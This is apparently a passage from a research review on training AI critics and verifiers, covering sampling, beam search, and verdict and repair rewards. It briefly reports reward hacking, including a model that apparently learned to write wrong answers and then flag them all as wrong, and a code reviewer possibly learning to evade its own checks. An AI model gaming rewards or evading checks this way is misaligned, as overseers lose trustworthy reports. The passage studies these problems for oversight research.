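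*Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) trains two models against each other, one to plant errors in mathematical solutions and the other to diagnose them. Five other models found the planted errors harder to correct than errors from a generator trained without an opponent. According to the paper, these stealthier errors made the diagnosing model better. CriticGPT's contractors also tried to write bugs that were hard to catch, by checking them against an existing critic, but in *Hide and Seek* the opponent improves throughout training.

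A model can practice on inserted errors without explaining them. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a model corrupts part of its own solution and then tries to reach the correct answer from there. The reward depends on the final answer. A model trained this way could become good at noticing that something has gone wrong and recovering from it, without becoming better at explaining the error to a person.

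*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that critics such as CriticGPT depend too heavily on human annotation to scale well. *DeepCritic* (2025) tests both human and automatic labels. Its critic first learns from about 4,500 written critiques of mathematical solutions. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on either 40,700 examples from PRM800K, where people marked individual steps as right or wrong, or 14,200 automatically labeled examples. Both sets of labels mark where a solution goes wrong, but the critic has to explain why.

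### Using human critiques to check a model's reasons

Other recent work again uses human critiques, but to score a model's explanations rather than to give it text to imitate. Much of it concerns generative reward models, which compare two answers, write a critique and then choose the better answer. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct choices. Because there are only two options, a model can choose correctly even when its critique is poor, and training then reinforces the critique along with the choice.

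*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on comparisons from the HelpSteer3 collection, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model chose the right answer because it was better structured, and said that both answers were factually correct. The human critic had preferred the same answer because the other one contained historical inaccuracies. Such mismatches were very rare on mathematical problems, because it is hard to reach the right answer by invalid reasoning.

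The researchers also tested how well models could judge critiques, using 49 hand-labeled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged the critiques directly and 92% of the time when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but the result resembles the one for CriticGPT's raters, who became more consistent when they had a description to compare with.

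Researchers gave a model a bonus when it made the correct choice and its main points matched the human ones closely enough. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, became better at choosing than when they were rewarded only for correct choices.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, extended the idea to comparisons for which nobody had written a critique. They used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label for the better answer. From the human critiques, an assistant model learned to list the key points that a good critique of any two answers should contain. A second assistant checked whether the critic covered each point correctly, left it out or got it wrong. If m points are correct, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique's score is

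score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three of five points right and omits the other two scores 0.75. If it makes false statements about those two points instead, it scores 0.6. The critic receives this score as a bonus only when it also chooses the right answer.

Li and colleagues tested plain imitation directly by training two models on the 12,000 human critiques. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for the small Qwen3-4B, but rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for the larger Gemma3-12B. Reinforcement learning on the same 12,000 examples, with a reward for giving the human critic's reasons as well as for choosing correctly, worked better than imitation for both models, reaching 65.9% and 66.6%. The full method, which also used the other 48,000 comparisons, reached 69.2% and 70.3%.

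These percentages measure verdicts, but another experiment also measured explanations. Li and colleagues trained Gemma3-12B with and without the bonus for good critiques, keeping the rest of the method the same. On HelpSteer3, the bonus barely changed the model's accuracy, which was 76.7% without it and 77.7% with it. But the share of correct choices that came with an unreliable critique fell from 25.8% to 17.1%. If both measurements cover the same comparisons, the model chose correctly but gave an unreliable critique in about 20% of all comparisons without the bonus and about 13% with it.

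This is better evidence of a narrowing gap than CriticGPT's preference scores, because explanations improved while verdicts stayed almost the same. However, the reward came from key points modeled on human critiques, and the experiment also measured reliability by agreement with human critiques, so the training may partly have taught the model what human critics tend to mention. A separate score for how closely the critiques matched human ones rose only from 15.0 to 19.4 out of 100. The model also writes its critique before its verdict, so the experiment provides no independent estimate of what it could have detected.

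### Has anyone repeated the discriminator comparison?

No published work appears to have repeated McAleese and colleagues' comparison for critics trained on inserted or human-rated flaws. *Critique-RL* (2025) comes fairly close because it treats accurate verdicts and helpful critiques as separate goals and trains for them in two stages. But it trains the same critic for both goals and has no separately trained discriminator to measure what the model can detect.

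Some benchmarks cannot show a gap between detecting and explaining flaws. According to *RealCritic* (2025), the earlier CriticBench counts a critique as high quality whenever its verdict is correct. A model that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason therefore gets full marks for its explanation.

OpenAI's later code reviewer doesn't settle the question either. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* credits CriticGPT with shaping its methods but describes the older critic as unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search a whole code base and run programs, and human evaluators judged whether its comments were correct and important. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews code, OpenAI watches for signs that the model has learned to avoid its own checks. OpenAI says it has no clean way to measure this directly, so it compares how often programmers change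 their code after a comment. They did so for 46% of comments on code written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on human code. OpenAI regards the reviewer as similarly effective on both, but these figures cover only the problems the reviewer reported.

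## Sampling many critiques and searching for the best

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a critic run eight times on the same answer can produce eight different critiques. One of them may name a flaw that the others miss. Drawing more samples is a simple way to find more flaws because it needs no new training data.

Extra samples are useful only if at least one critique names the flaw and a person or a scoring model can then pick it out from the others. The chance that at least one critique names the flaw is called coverage, and picking that critique out is called selection.

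Suppose a critic names the flaw in an answer 20% of the time, and 30% of its critiques report a flaw that doesn't exist. If the critiques are independent, the chance that at least one of n names the flaw is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Critiques drawn | Chance that one names the flaw | False critiques on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 83% | 2.4 |
| 16 | 97% | 4.8 |

With eight critiques, a perfect scorer would have an 83% chance of finding one that names the flaw. A scorer that picked at random would have a 20% chance, the same as drawing a single critique. Rejecting the answer whenever any critique reports a flaw would avoid the need to select, but it would reject most sound answers. If 30% of critiques of a sound answer are false alarms, eight critiques will include at least one false alarm 94% of the time.

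Real critiques of the same answer are not independent. A critic could also average 20% by naming only the same fifth of the flaws every time, and its coverage would stay at 20% however many samples it drew. Saunders and colleagues removed duplicates from eight critiques of the misspelled summary, and the five that remained were all about one word.

### Best-of-eight critiques in the 2022 tests

In the 2022 tests, the detection–critique gap shrank when people read eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but did not seem to close. Saunders and colleagues also tried sampling eight critiques and showing people only the one with the highest helpfulness score. People chose better answers with this critique than with a single unselected one, but worse answers than with all eight.

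The helpfulness score must therefore sometimes have ranked a less useful critique above the most useful one. This may have happened with the summary about coronavirus measures in Los Angeles. The model gave its highest score, 0.892, to a complaint that the last sentence was irrelevant. The critique that pointed out the false claim about the Navy ship came second, with 0.779. Humans labeled both "helpful", but the false claim is arguably the more serious flaw. The researchers had not trained the score to predict how serious a flaw is.

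When the helpfulness score replaced the human rating altogether, using the best of eight critiques instead of one gave no clear improvement, although it may have helped the largest models.

Another appendix experiment, again with people rating the critiques, increased the number of answers to choose from. Choosing from four answers gave better results than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four. A larger set is more likely to include a bad answer whose flaw the critic fails to name, and this method makes such an answer look best.

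Selection helped more clearly when the model used critiques to revise its own answers. Revisions based on a critique seemed better than revisions made without one, but only when the researchers selected the critique by helpfulness score. Sampling more critiques to choose from helped further. The model may have done even better by writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the one its discriminator rated highest. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision.

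### Honest and misleading summaries

To avoid relying on human judgements of which answer was better, the researchers also paired their deliberately flawed summaries with honest ones written by the same labelers. The task was to pick the honest summary.

The largest model wrote N critiques of each of two summaries, and the researchers took the highest helpfulness score among each summary's critiques. They counted the summary with the lower score as the honest one, and compared this method with using the discriminator's score.

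Accuracy rose with N but never reached the discriminator's, and it seemed to be levelling off. Saunders and colleagues regarded the method as a very simple form of debate, in which one model gives an answer, another criticizes it and a judge decides whether the criticism holds. They concluded that this version would probably work less well on summaries than training directly on human labels.

One likely reason for the plateau is that sampling more critiques also raises the top critique score for the honest summary. Any short summary leaves something out, so a critic with enough attempts will usually find a fair complaint about it. If that complaint scores as high for helpfulness as one about the deliberate flaw, the two summaries look equally bad. The researchers suspected that the score favored nitpicks and thought a model trained to judge severity might do better.

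The plateau could therefore have two causes, with different implications for the gap. The critic may never have named the deliberate flaw, in which case more samples would not help. Or it may have named the flaw in some samples, but the score did not rank those critiques above trivial ones. Checking by hand whether any of the N critiques named the deliberate flaw would help distinguish the two.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

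McAleese and colleagues built a more elaborate search for CriticGPT, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It extends a critique one comment at a time, and uses the reward model, trained on contractors' rankings of critiques, to decide which versions to continue. It works as follows:

1. Start the critique with the symbols that open a quotation from the code. The critic then has to quote a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
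2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the marker that ends each of these critiques, and also the last paragraph if it quotes nothing. Add the opening symbols again, so that the critic has to make another comment, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until there have been four rounds in total.
5. Rank the critiques from all four rounds by the formula below, and output the best.

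ranking score = reward + (bonus × number of quoted passages)

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, which makes 28.

A critic normally stops when it generates an end marker. Removing that marker forces it to write another comment. If the comment names a real bug, the critic was able to describe a bug it would otherwise have left out. But the critic has to comment even when there are no bugs left to find, so this method can also produce false critiques.

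The bonus controls how much length counts. Here is an example with three possible critiques and made-up rewards:

| Critique | Reward | Score with bonus 0.1 | Score with bonus 0.3 | Score with bonus 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 quoted passages | 2.0 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 quoted passages | 1.6 | 2.0 | **2.8** | 4.0 |
| 6 quoted passages | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | **4.1** |

The reward model gives the longest critique the lowest score, perhaps because some of its comments are false or trivial. With a large enough bonus for length, that critique is selected anyway. Developers can therefore change how thorough the critic is by adjusting the bonus, without retraining the critic.

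McAleese and colleagues tested four bonuses, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, the longer critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. Throughout the project, models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for people who use the critiques to rate code. Finding out was too expensive, because they would have had to collect separate ratings and train a separate model for each setting.

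They also ran the search on ordinary ChatGPT, scoring its critiques with the same reward model. The search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no bonus size made them as precise as CriticGPT's could be. Even with the smallest bonus, they quoted four passages on average, as many as CriticGPT's did in its standard setting.

The reward model scores each critique as a whole, so a false comment can survive if the rest of the critique is good. A search can also choose only among the critiques that a model writes. If nearly all of them contain a false comment, the search will rarely find a clean one, even with a good scorer. Critic training seems to have solved this problem, which selection could not, by making false comments less common.

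### Running a verifier many times

More recent systems often run a verifier repeatedly and reject an answer if any run finds an error. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used this rule on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model wrote a proof, then acted as verifier and listed the proof's problems, sorting them into critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional step removed unfounded complaints. The model revised the proof to address the rest, and the cycle repeated. The system accepted a proof only after it passed five checks.

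With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems. When the same models wrote 32 solutions and picked the most promising one, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. The critiques probably contributed to the improvement, since they identified what to fix, but the system also gave the model more time to work on each proof. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's accuracy. They say that in their experience it seldom misses critical errors, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. They also say it sometimes flags steps that mathematicians would accept.

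If a verifier misses a serious error 30% of the time, five independent checks will all miss it only 0.2% of the time. But if it wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time, only 59% of sound proofs will pass all five. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also requires a proof to pass every check, and points out that extra runs can only add objections. Recall therefore tends to rise with the number of runs while precision falls.

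These calculations assume independent checks, but repeated reviews by the same model can miss the same flaws. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how much repetition adds. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and a GPT-5.6 model reviewed them. The sample included 110 defective functions that had passed the tests shown to both models but failed a hidden set, and 150 functions that had passed both sets. A function counted as flagged if the reviewer raised any objection serious enough to block it.

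One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions. Eight readings together flagged 30.0%, counting every function that at least one of them flagged. If the readings had been independent, with the same 10.7% chance of flagging each defective function, eight would have flagged about 60%. The total was still growing at the eighth reading, which added almost two percentage points. But the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the functions that passed every test. Twenty readings pooled from three groups of models flagged 48.2% of the defective functions and 36.0% of the passing ones.

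Extra readings were an even worse bargain on scientific code. When Dong's instructions asked the reviewer to judge only one step of a larger problem, going from one reading to eight had these effects:

| | One reading | Eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| Defective code flagged | 61.7% | 72.8% |
| Correct code flagged | 19.8% | 36.0% |

The share of code flagged rose by 11 percentage points for defective code and by 16 for correct code. Code counted as correct if it passed its tests, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been justified.

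Dong's percentages measure detection more directly than explanation, because an objection to a defective function counted even if it described the wrong problem. Some of the defects may have been impossible to identify from the information given. The first three groups of models missed 57 of the 110 defective functions in every reading. Two models examined these 57 cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the written instructions did not determine what the function should return. One of the two models had also run the study, and no person checked the labels.

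Repeated readings add little if they barely differ. Dong ran one Claude reviewer at a setting that removes most of the randomness, and its verdict changed between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective functions. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) varies the readings deliberately. Its verifier checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. With n rounds, it makes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks. This was the most efficient of the three methods the paper tested, possibly because a verifier that misses an error in a long proof may notice it in a short passage.

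### Voting among critiques

Taking a vote among several checks produces fewer false alarms than rejecting an answer after a single objection. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each mathematical solution 16 times and took a majority vote on whether each step was correct. The researchers also labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

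They then used the checks to train smaller models to find the first wrong step in a solution. One model only labeled each step as right or wrong, while another also explained each label. The scores below, out of 100, combine accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Training data | Labels only | Labels with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

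The same model did the checking in both rows, so the improvement came from running it more often. Having it critique and revise its own first check also helped, but less than the vote. The model that wrote explanations was worse at finding the first wrong step, but its disadvantage shrank from 4.1 to 1.8 points when both models learned from the vote. The score doesn't depend on whether the explanations were right, so it doesn't measure the detection–critique gap.

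Majority voting works when a model is right more often than not. It would not help the critic in the earlier example, which names the flaw 20% of the time. At least one of 16 independent critiques would name the flaw 97% of the time, but a majority would do so less than 1% of the time, so a vote would discard nearly all the correct explanations. Dong cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of errors in scientific papers by Son, Hong and colleagues, in which repeated runs rarely found the same errors. A majority vote there would probably discard many of the real errors found.

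The benefit also depends on how hard the problems are. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that combining up to 64 critiques improved its critic's judgements by 4% on problems from AIME 2025, a US high-school mathematics competition. The improvement was smaller on a set of Olympiad problems. The paper suggests these may have been too hard for the model that wrote the solutions.

### What sampling reveals about a model's abilities

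If one of eight critiques correctly explains a flaw, the critic was able to produce that explanation without further training, and judging it by a single critique would have underestimated its ability. But the correct critique might also have been a lucky guess, especially when only a few critiques are possible.

If exactly one digit of a seven-digit sum is wrong in the 2022 addition task, a critic could name any of seven digits and propose any of nine other values for it, which makes 63 possible critiques. A critic guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 64 samples. It is far less likely to guess an explanation like the one about "/safedir", so a correct critique of code is better evidence of ability than a correct critique of addition, even if it appears only once.

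A correct critique is also less likely to be a lucky guess if the model can recognise it as correct, as it did with its helpfulness scores for the misspelled summary. If only a human can tell which critique is right, sampling may still help them, but they are supplying some of the necessary knowledge.

Conversely, a model may have information that never appears in its samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether each answer was correct.

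For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

For example, the researchers asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. It never produced "Volvo Buses", but it did produce "Volvo", which also counted as correct. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

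Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often different ways of choosing an answer would be right, averaged over the three models.

| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual single answer, taking the likeliest word each time | 21.2% |
| Probe's choice from the 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice when the correct answer is added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice from the 1,000 samples | 44.3% |

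Coverage was 44.3%, so a perfect scorer would have done much better than the probe with the same samples. But coverage also limited the probe. Adding the missing correct answers raised its accuracy by more than eight percentage points, and reranking the original samples could not have achieved that for those questions.

The experiment used small models and concerned facts rather than flaws. The probe may also sometimes have ranked a correct answer first by luck, or because of a cue unrelated to the fact. Still, a discriminator and a critic could differ in the same way. If a critic never mentions a flaw in 1,000 independent samples, its chance of mentioning that flaw is probably below 0.3% per sample, but a discriminator or a probe might still detect it.

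Changing the instructions may also produce critiques that repeated sampling seldom does. Dong added one sentence telling the code reviewer to find "what the visible tests do not cover". Reading each of 56 defective functions once, the reviewer flagged 25 with this sentence and 10 without it. The sentence may also have caused more false alarms, since the share of correct functions flagged rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance. The model was the same in both cases, so its low rate without the sentence was a poor guide to how many defective functions it could flag.

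## Rewarding critics for correct verdicts and successful repairs

A program can check answers to many mathematical and programming problems, so developers can train a critic by reinforcement learning without people writing or rating critiques. They can reward the critic for judging an answer correctly, or give its critique to a generator (a model that writes and revises answers) and reward the critic if the revised answer is right.

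Let R(y) be 1 if an answer y is correct and 0 if it is not. The critic reads y and writes a critique c, which ends with a verdict of 1 for "correct" or 0 for "wrong". The generator reads the critique and writes a refinement, y′. The two rewards are

verdict reward = 1 if the verdict in c equals R(y), and 0 otherwise

repair reward = R(y′)

Neither formula checks the explanation. The verdict reward ignores it, and the repair reward depends on it only through its effect on the generator.

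Suppose a shop takes 20% off a $50 jacket and then another 10% off the reduced price. The correct price is $36, but the generator adds the discounts together and answers $35. Here are four possible critiques:

| Critique | Verdict reward | Repair reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong. The 10% comes off $40, not $50. | 1 | Very likely 1 |
| Wrong. Check your work. | 1 | 1 if the generator solves the problem afresh |
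| Wrong. You forgot the sales tax. | 1 | 1 if the generator ignores the complaint and finds the real error |
| Correct. | 0 | 1 if the generator finds the error anyway |

Only the first critique names the flaw, but any of the four could earn a reward. A critic can also earn the verdict reward by guessing.

The repair reward can even favor vague critiques. Suppose "Check your work" leads to a correct refinement 40% of the time and naming the real flaw raises this to 70%, but naming a false one lowers it to 10% because the generator follows bad advice. If the critic always names a specific flaw and is right with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q), which exceeds 0.4 only when q is above 0.5. A critic that could correctly explain 45% of the flaws it detected would earn 0.37 by always being specific and 0.40 by always being vague. If it could tell when its explanations were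 right, it would earn more by being specific only in those cases.

### Training a code critic on repairs alone

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* used a method called CTRL to train a code critic with the repair reward. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic changed during training. It trained on 18,820 programming tasks with tests from TACO, a collection taken from competition websites. Each critique had to contain an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the critic was instructed not to supply the solution.

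The training had two stages:

1. The generator wrote a program for each problem, and the researchers ran it against the tests. They gave the results to the model as a hint and asked it to write a critique. They then removed the hints and fine-tuned the critic to produce the same critiques without them.
2. The critic wrote eight critiques of each program, and the generator revised the program once for each critique. A critique earned 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 if it didn't.

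The second stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares outputs written for the same input:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight critiques lead to working programs, those two each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six have about −0.6 each. Training makes the first two more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero. This partly protects against rewarding empty critiques, because a program the generator would fix regardless of the critique has no effect on the critic.

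The reward applies to the whole critique. The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm used for CriticGPT. PPO relies on a second network to predict rewards, but the predictions were unstable, and they suggest that it was hard to learn which parts of a critique had contributed to the result. GRPO doesn't use a second network, but it still rewards a false sentence along with a useful one if the repair succeeds.

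The researchers tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The verdict score below is the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing programs, where F1 combines precision and recall.

| Critic | Programs that pass after one revision | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 7.9% | – |
| Untrained model | 8.4% | 61.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 8.4% | 68.6 |
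| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 69.1 |

Fine-tuning improved the verdicts but not the repairs, and reinforcement learning did roughly the reverse. The 3.4-point gain from reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the gap between detecting and explaining flaws narrowed, because most of it came from breaking fewer working programs. The share of all programs that went from passing to failing fell from 3.0% to 0.9%, while the share that went from failing to passing rose only from 3.5% to 4.7%. A critic can avoid breaking working programs by leaving them alone, which doesn't require it to explain any flaw.

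Informative critiques probably help with repairs. When the generator saw only the raw test results, 9.0% of its revised programs passed. When the model first wrote a critique based on those results, 11.8% passed. The trained critic matched this figure without seeing any test results.

The critic may also have learned to recommend starting again. For programs that failed every test, the hint in the first stage recommended "a fresh restart". After reinforcement learning, the revised programs' average similarity to the originals was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model wrote the critiques. On another benchmark, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

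One of the paper's samples shows how this can happen. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counted each kind separately and added the totals, so it counted some substrings twice. For the string "01" with k equal to 1, it would return 6 when the answer is 3. The critique mentioned a problem with overlap, but also falsely claimed that the program failed to consider every substring. It then recommended checking all the substrings one by one. A generator could follow that advice and get the right answer without learning about the double counting, though its program would be slower.

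In another sample, the task was to check that every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The critique's complaint, that the program also required even numbers in the even positions, is specific and easy for a programmer to check. The study measured verdicts and repairs but not how often the critic's analysis identified the real bug, so it did not compare explanation with detection.

### Training the verdict first

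*Critique-RL* examined what the repair reward does to a critic's verdicts. Its first experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The researchers tried three versions of the reward, which differ in how they treat the answers before and after revision:

| Version | Wrong to right | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
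|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refinement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Extra credit for corrections | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two versions, the critic became too conservative. It spoiled fewer right answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. With the third, it fixed more wrong answers but encouraged too many changes to right ones. Under all three, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and got worse on the other. The researchers suggest this happened because the rewards depend on the generator's answers and never directly on the verdict.

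They therefore trained the critic for its verdicts first. In the second stage, they added the repair reward but kept two safeguards for the verdicts:

stage one = verdict reward − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

stage two = repair reward + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × (distance from the stage-one model)

The distance terms measure how far the critic's probabilities for its outputs have moved, and the β values set the weight of each term. The main experiments trained critics with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three collections of mathematical problems. These are the results for the smaller critic on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the generator was right 36.9% of the time without a critic:

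| Training after fine-tuning | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Repair reward alone, as in CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Stage one only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Stage two only | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Both stages, no verdict safeguards in stage two | 77.7% | 47.3% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The repair reward alone barely improved verdicts. Combining the two rewards mattered more than the order of training, since stage two by itself came within about three points of the full method on verdicts and one point on revised answers.

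Stage one raised verdict accuracy by 12 points but accuracy after revision by less than 2, and part of that second gain may have come from leaving right answers alone. Detection therefore seems to have improved much more than useful explanation, so this stage may have widened the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, the critic recognised a wrong answer after stage one, but its suggestion led to another wrong answer. After stage two, it gave a suggestion that worked.

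To separate useful feedback from correct verdicts, the researchers also ran a test in which an outside checker identified the wrong answers and the critic only had to help the generator fix them. The fully trained critic still did better than critics trained in other ways, so better verdicts cannot explain all of its advantage. This result is better evidence of improved feedback than the overall accuracy is, although the generator may have fixed some answers by itself.

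*Critique-RL* also had GPT-4o rate the quality of 600 critiques that had led the generator from a wrong answer to a right one, giving it the correct solutions for reference. GPT-4o rated 93.3% as high quality and judged the verdict correct in 96.2%. By its count, nearly 4% of these successful repairs followed a critique that misjudged the original answer.

All 600 critiques came from successful repairs, so the ratings don't show how good the critic's explanations were when a repair failed. The researchers also did not report the same ratings for the critic before training. *Critique-RL* measured verdicts and repairs separately, but not how many of its detected flaws the critic could explain.

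The researchers extended the method to news summaries, which no simple program can mark as right or wrong. A reward model scored their quality, and the critic had to predict the score. The critic's average error fell from 2.8 points to 1.0 on a ten-point scale, and the revised summaries scored higher. Here, both rewards depend on another model's judgement, so the critic may learn to miss the same flaws the reward model misses.

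### Judging each step of a solution

A correct verdict on a whole answer doesn't show where the error is. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop after each step of its own solution, write a short justification, and mark the step correct or incorrect.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,056 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, a small reward for following the format, and a critique reward. The critique reward was the verdict reward applied to the last step, where the final answer can be checked. It affected only the critiques in the output. The researchers expected it to improve earlier critiques too, just as rewarding a correct final answer can improve the reasoning before it.

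The averages below cover five mathematical benchmarks. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is low if either column is low.

| Training | Right answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 98.8% | 11.4% | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 95.7% | 21.2% | 34.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 89.8% | 42.6% | 56.1 |

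After fine-tuning, the model called only 4% of its answers wrong, although 27% were. The critique reward corrected much of this bias toward approval but also caused more false alarms, and the model still missed more than half of its wrong answers.

The share of wrong steps that the model recognised rose from 31.6% without the critique reward to 57.3% with it, although the reward had checked only the last step. Finding the wrong step is closer to explaining a flaw than judging the whole answer is. However, the reference labels for the steps came from GPT-5-mini, and a model can identify the wrong step but give a bad reason. Xu and colleagues scored the model's step labels but not its written justifications. Their samples include one critique that identified a misread condition in the problem and another that missed a conversion error, in which 3 megaparsecs became 3,000 parsecs instead of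 3 million.

The critiques also had little effect on the answers. The trained model solved 48.4% of the problems when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when the researchers turned them off. The experiment used one small model and one training run, so it is unclear whether larger models would make more use of their own critiques.

### Lucky verdicts and spoiled answers

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, call the verdict reward noisy because it also goes to critiques that reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. They trained one model both to solve problems and to critique its solutions. The model wrote several answers to each question, then several critiques of a selected answer, which they call a second-order rollout. Most of the answers were wrong, so the critic could have received a high reward by rejecting every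 answer.

To prevent this, the researchers kept one right and one wrong answer to each question and dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. A critic that rejects every answer is then right only half the time. Balancing the answers this way raised the average verdict accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 74.9% to 78.6%. Keeping the unbalanced answers but giving more weight to the rarer kind raised it to 77.4%.

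A balanced set still rewards lucky guesses, so Yang and colleagues added a reward for repairs. The critic earned 0.7 for a correct verdict. The generator then wrote n refinements, of which k were correct, and the critic earned a further

0.7 × k/n if its verdict was "wrong"

0.1 × k/n if its verdict was "correct"

The experiments used one refinement per critique to save computation, so luck still has a large effect on the reward. A critique that rejected a wrong answer earned 1.4 if it led to a repair and 0.7 if it didn't. This favors critiques that help, and verdict accuracy improved. But as the formula is written, a critic that wrongly rejects a correct answer also earns 0.7 if the generator's refined answer is still correct.

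Training on critiques alone produced a more extreme failure. When the model had to critique answers it had just written but got no reward for solving the problems, it apparently learned to write wrong answers and then call them all wrong, which made its verdicts correct but its critiques useless. Using a fixed set of answers prevented this, as did also rewarding correct answers. The researchers evaluated critiques mainly by the accuracy of their verdicts because they considered the reasoning too hard to check. Their results therefore show that detection improved, but not whether explanations improved as much.

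A related problem is that criticism can lead a generator to abandon a right answer. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, addressed this by training the model that receives the criticism. It answered a science question, read a standard message that challenged its answer, supported it or asked it to check, and then answered again. The reward was

- +1 if a wrong answer became right;
- +0.6 if a right answer stayed right;
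- −0.1 if a wrong answer stayed wrong;
- −1 if a right answer became wrong.

A reward for the final answer alone would not distinguish between the first two cases or between the last two. The researchers chose a small penalty for answers that stayed wrong because the question might have been too hard for the model. They also varied the tone of the messages at random so that the model could not learn to change its answer whenever it was criticized.

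Across three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after the message rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. A separately trained model also tidied up the final answers before scoring, so the reward may not account for the whole increase. *ReCrit* measured only whether answers were right before and after the message. The messages contained no information about any flaw, so the model made any corrections without an explanation of what was wrong.

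### Repairs that don't depend on the explanation

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, treat vague advice as an advantage. They argue that a weak critic can help a stronger model without solving the problem or finding every error. The critic may only need to suggest that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking, as long as the advice is not misleading.

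In their first tests, a model with 3.8 billion parameters criticized the answers of one with 14 billion. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, the larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% after one revision. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. When the researchers counted a question as solved if any of 16 answers was right, accuracy on GPQA rose from 83.8% to 90.4%.

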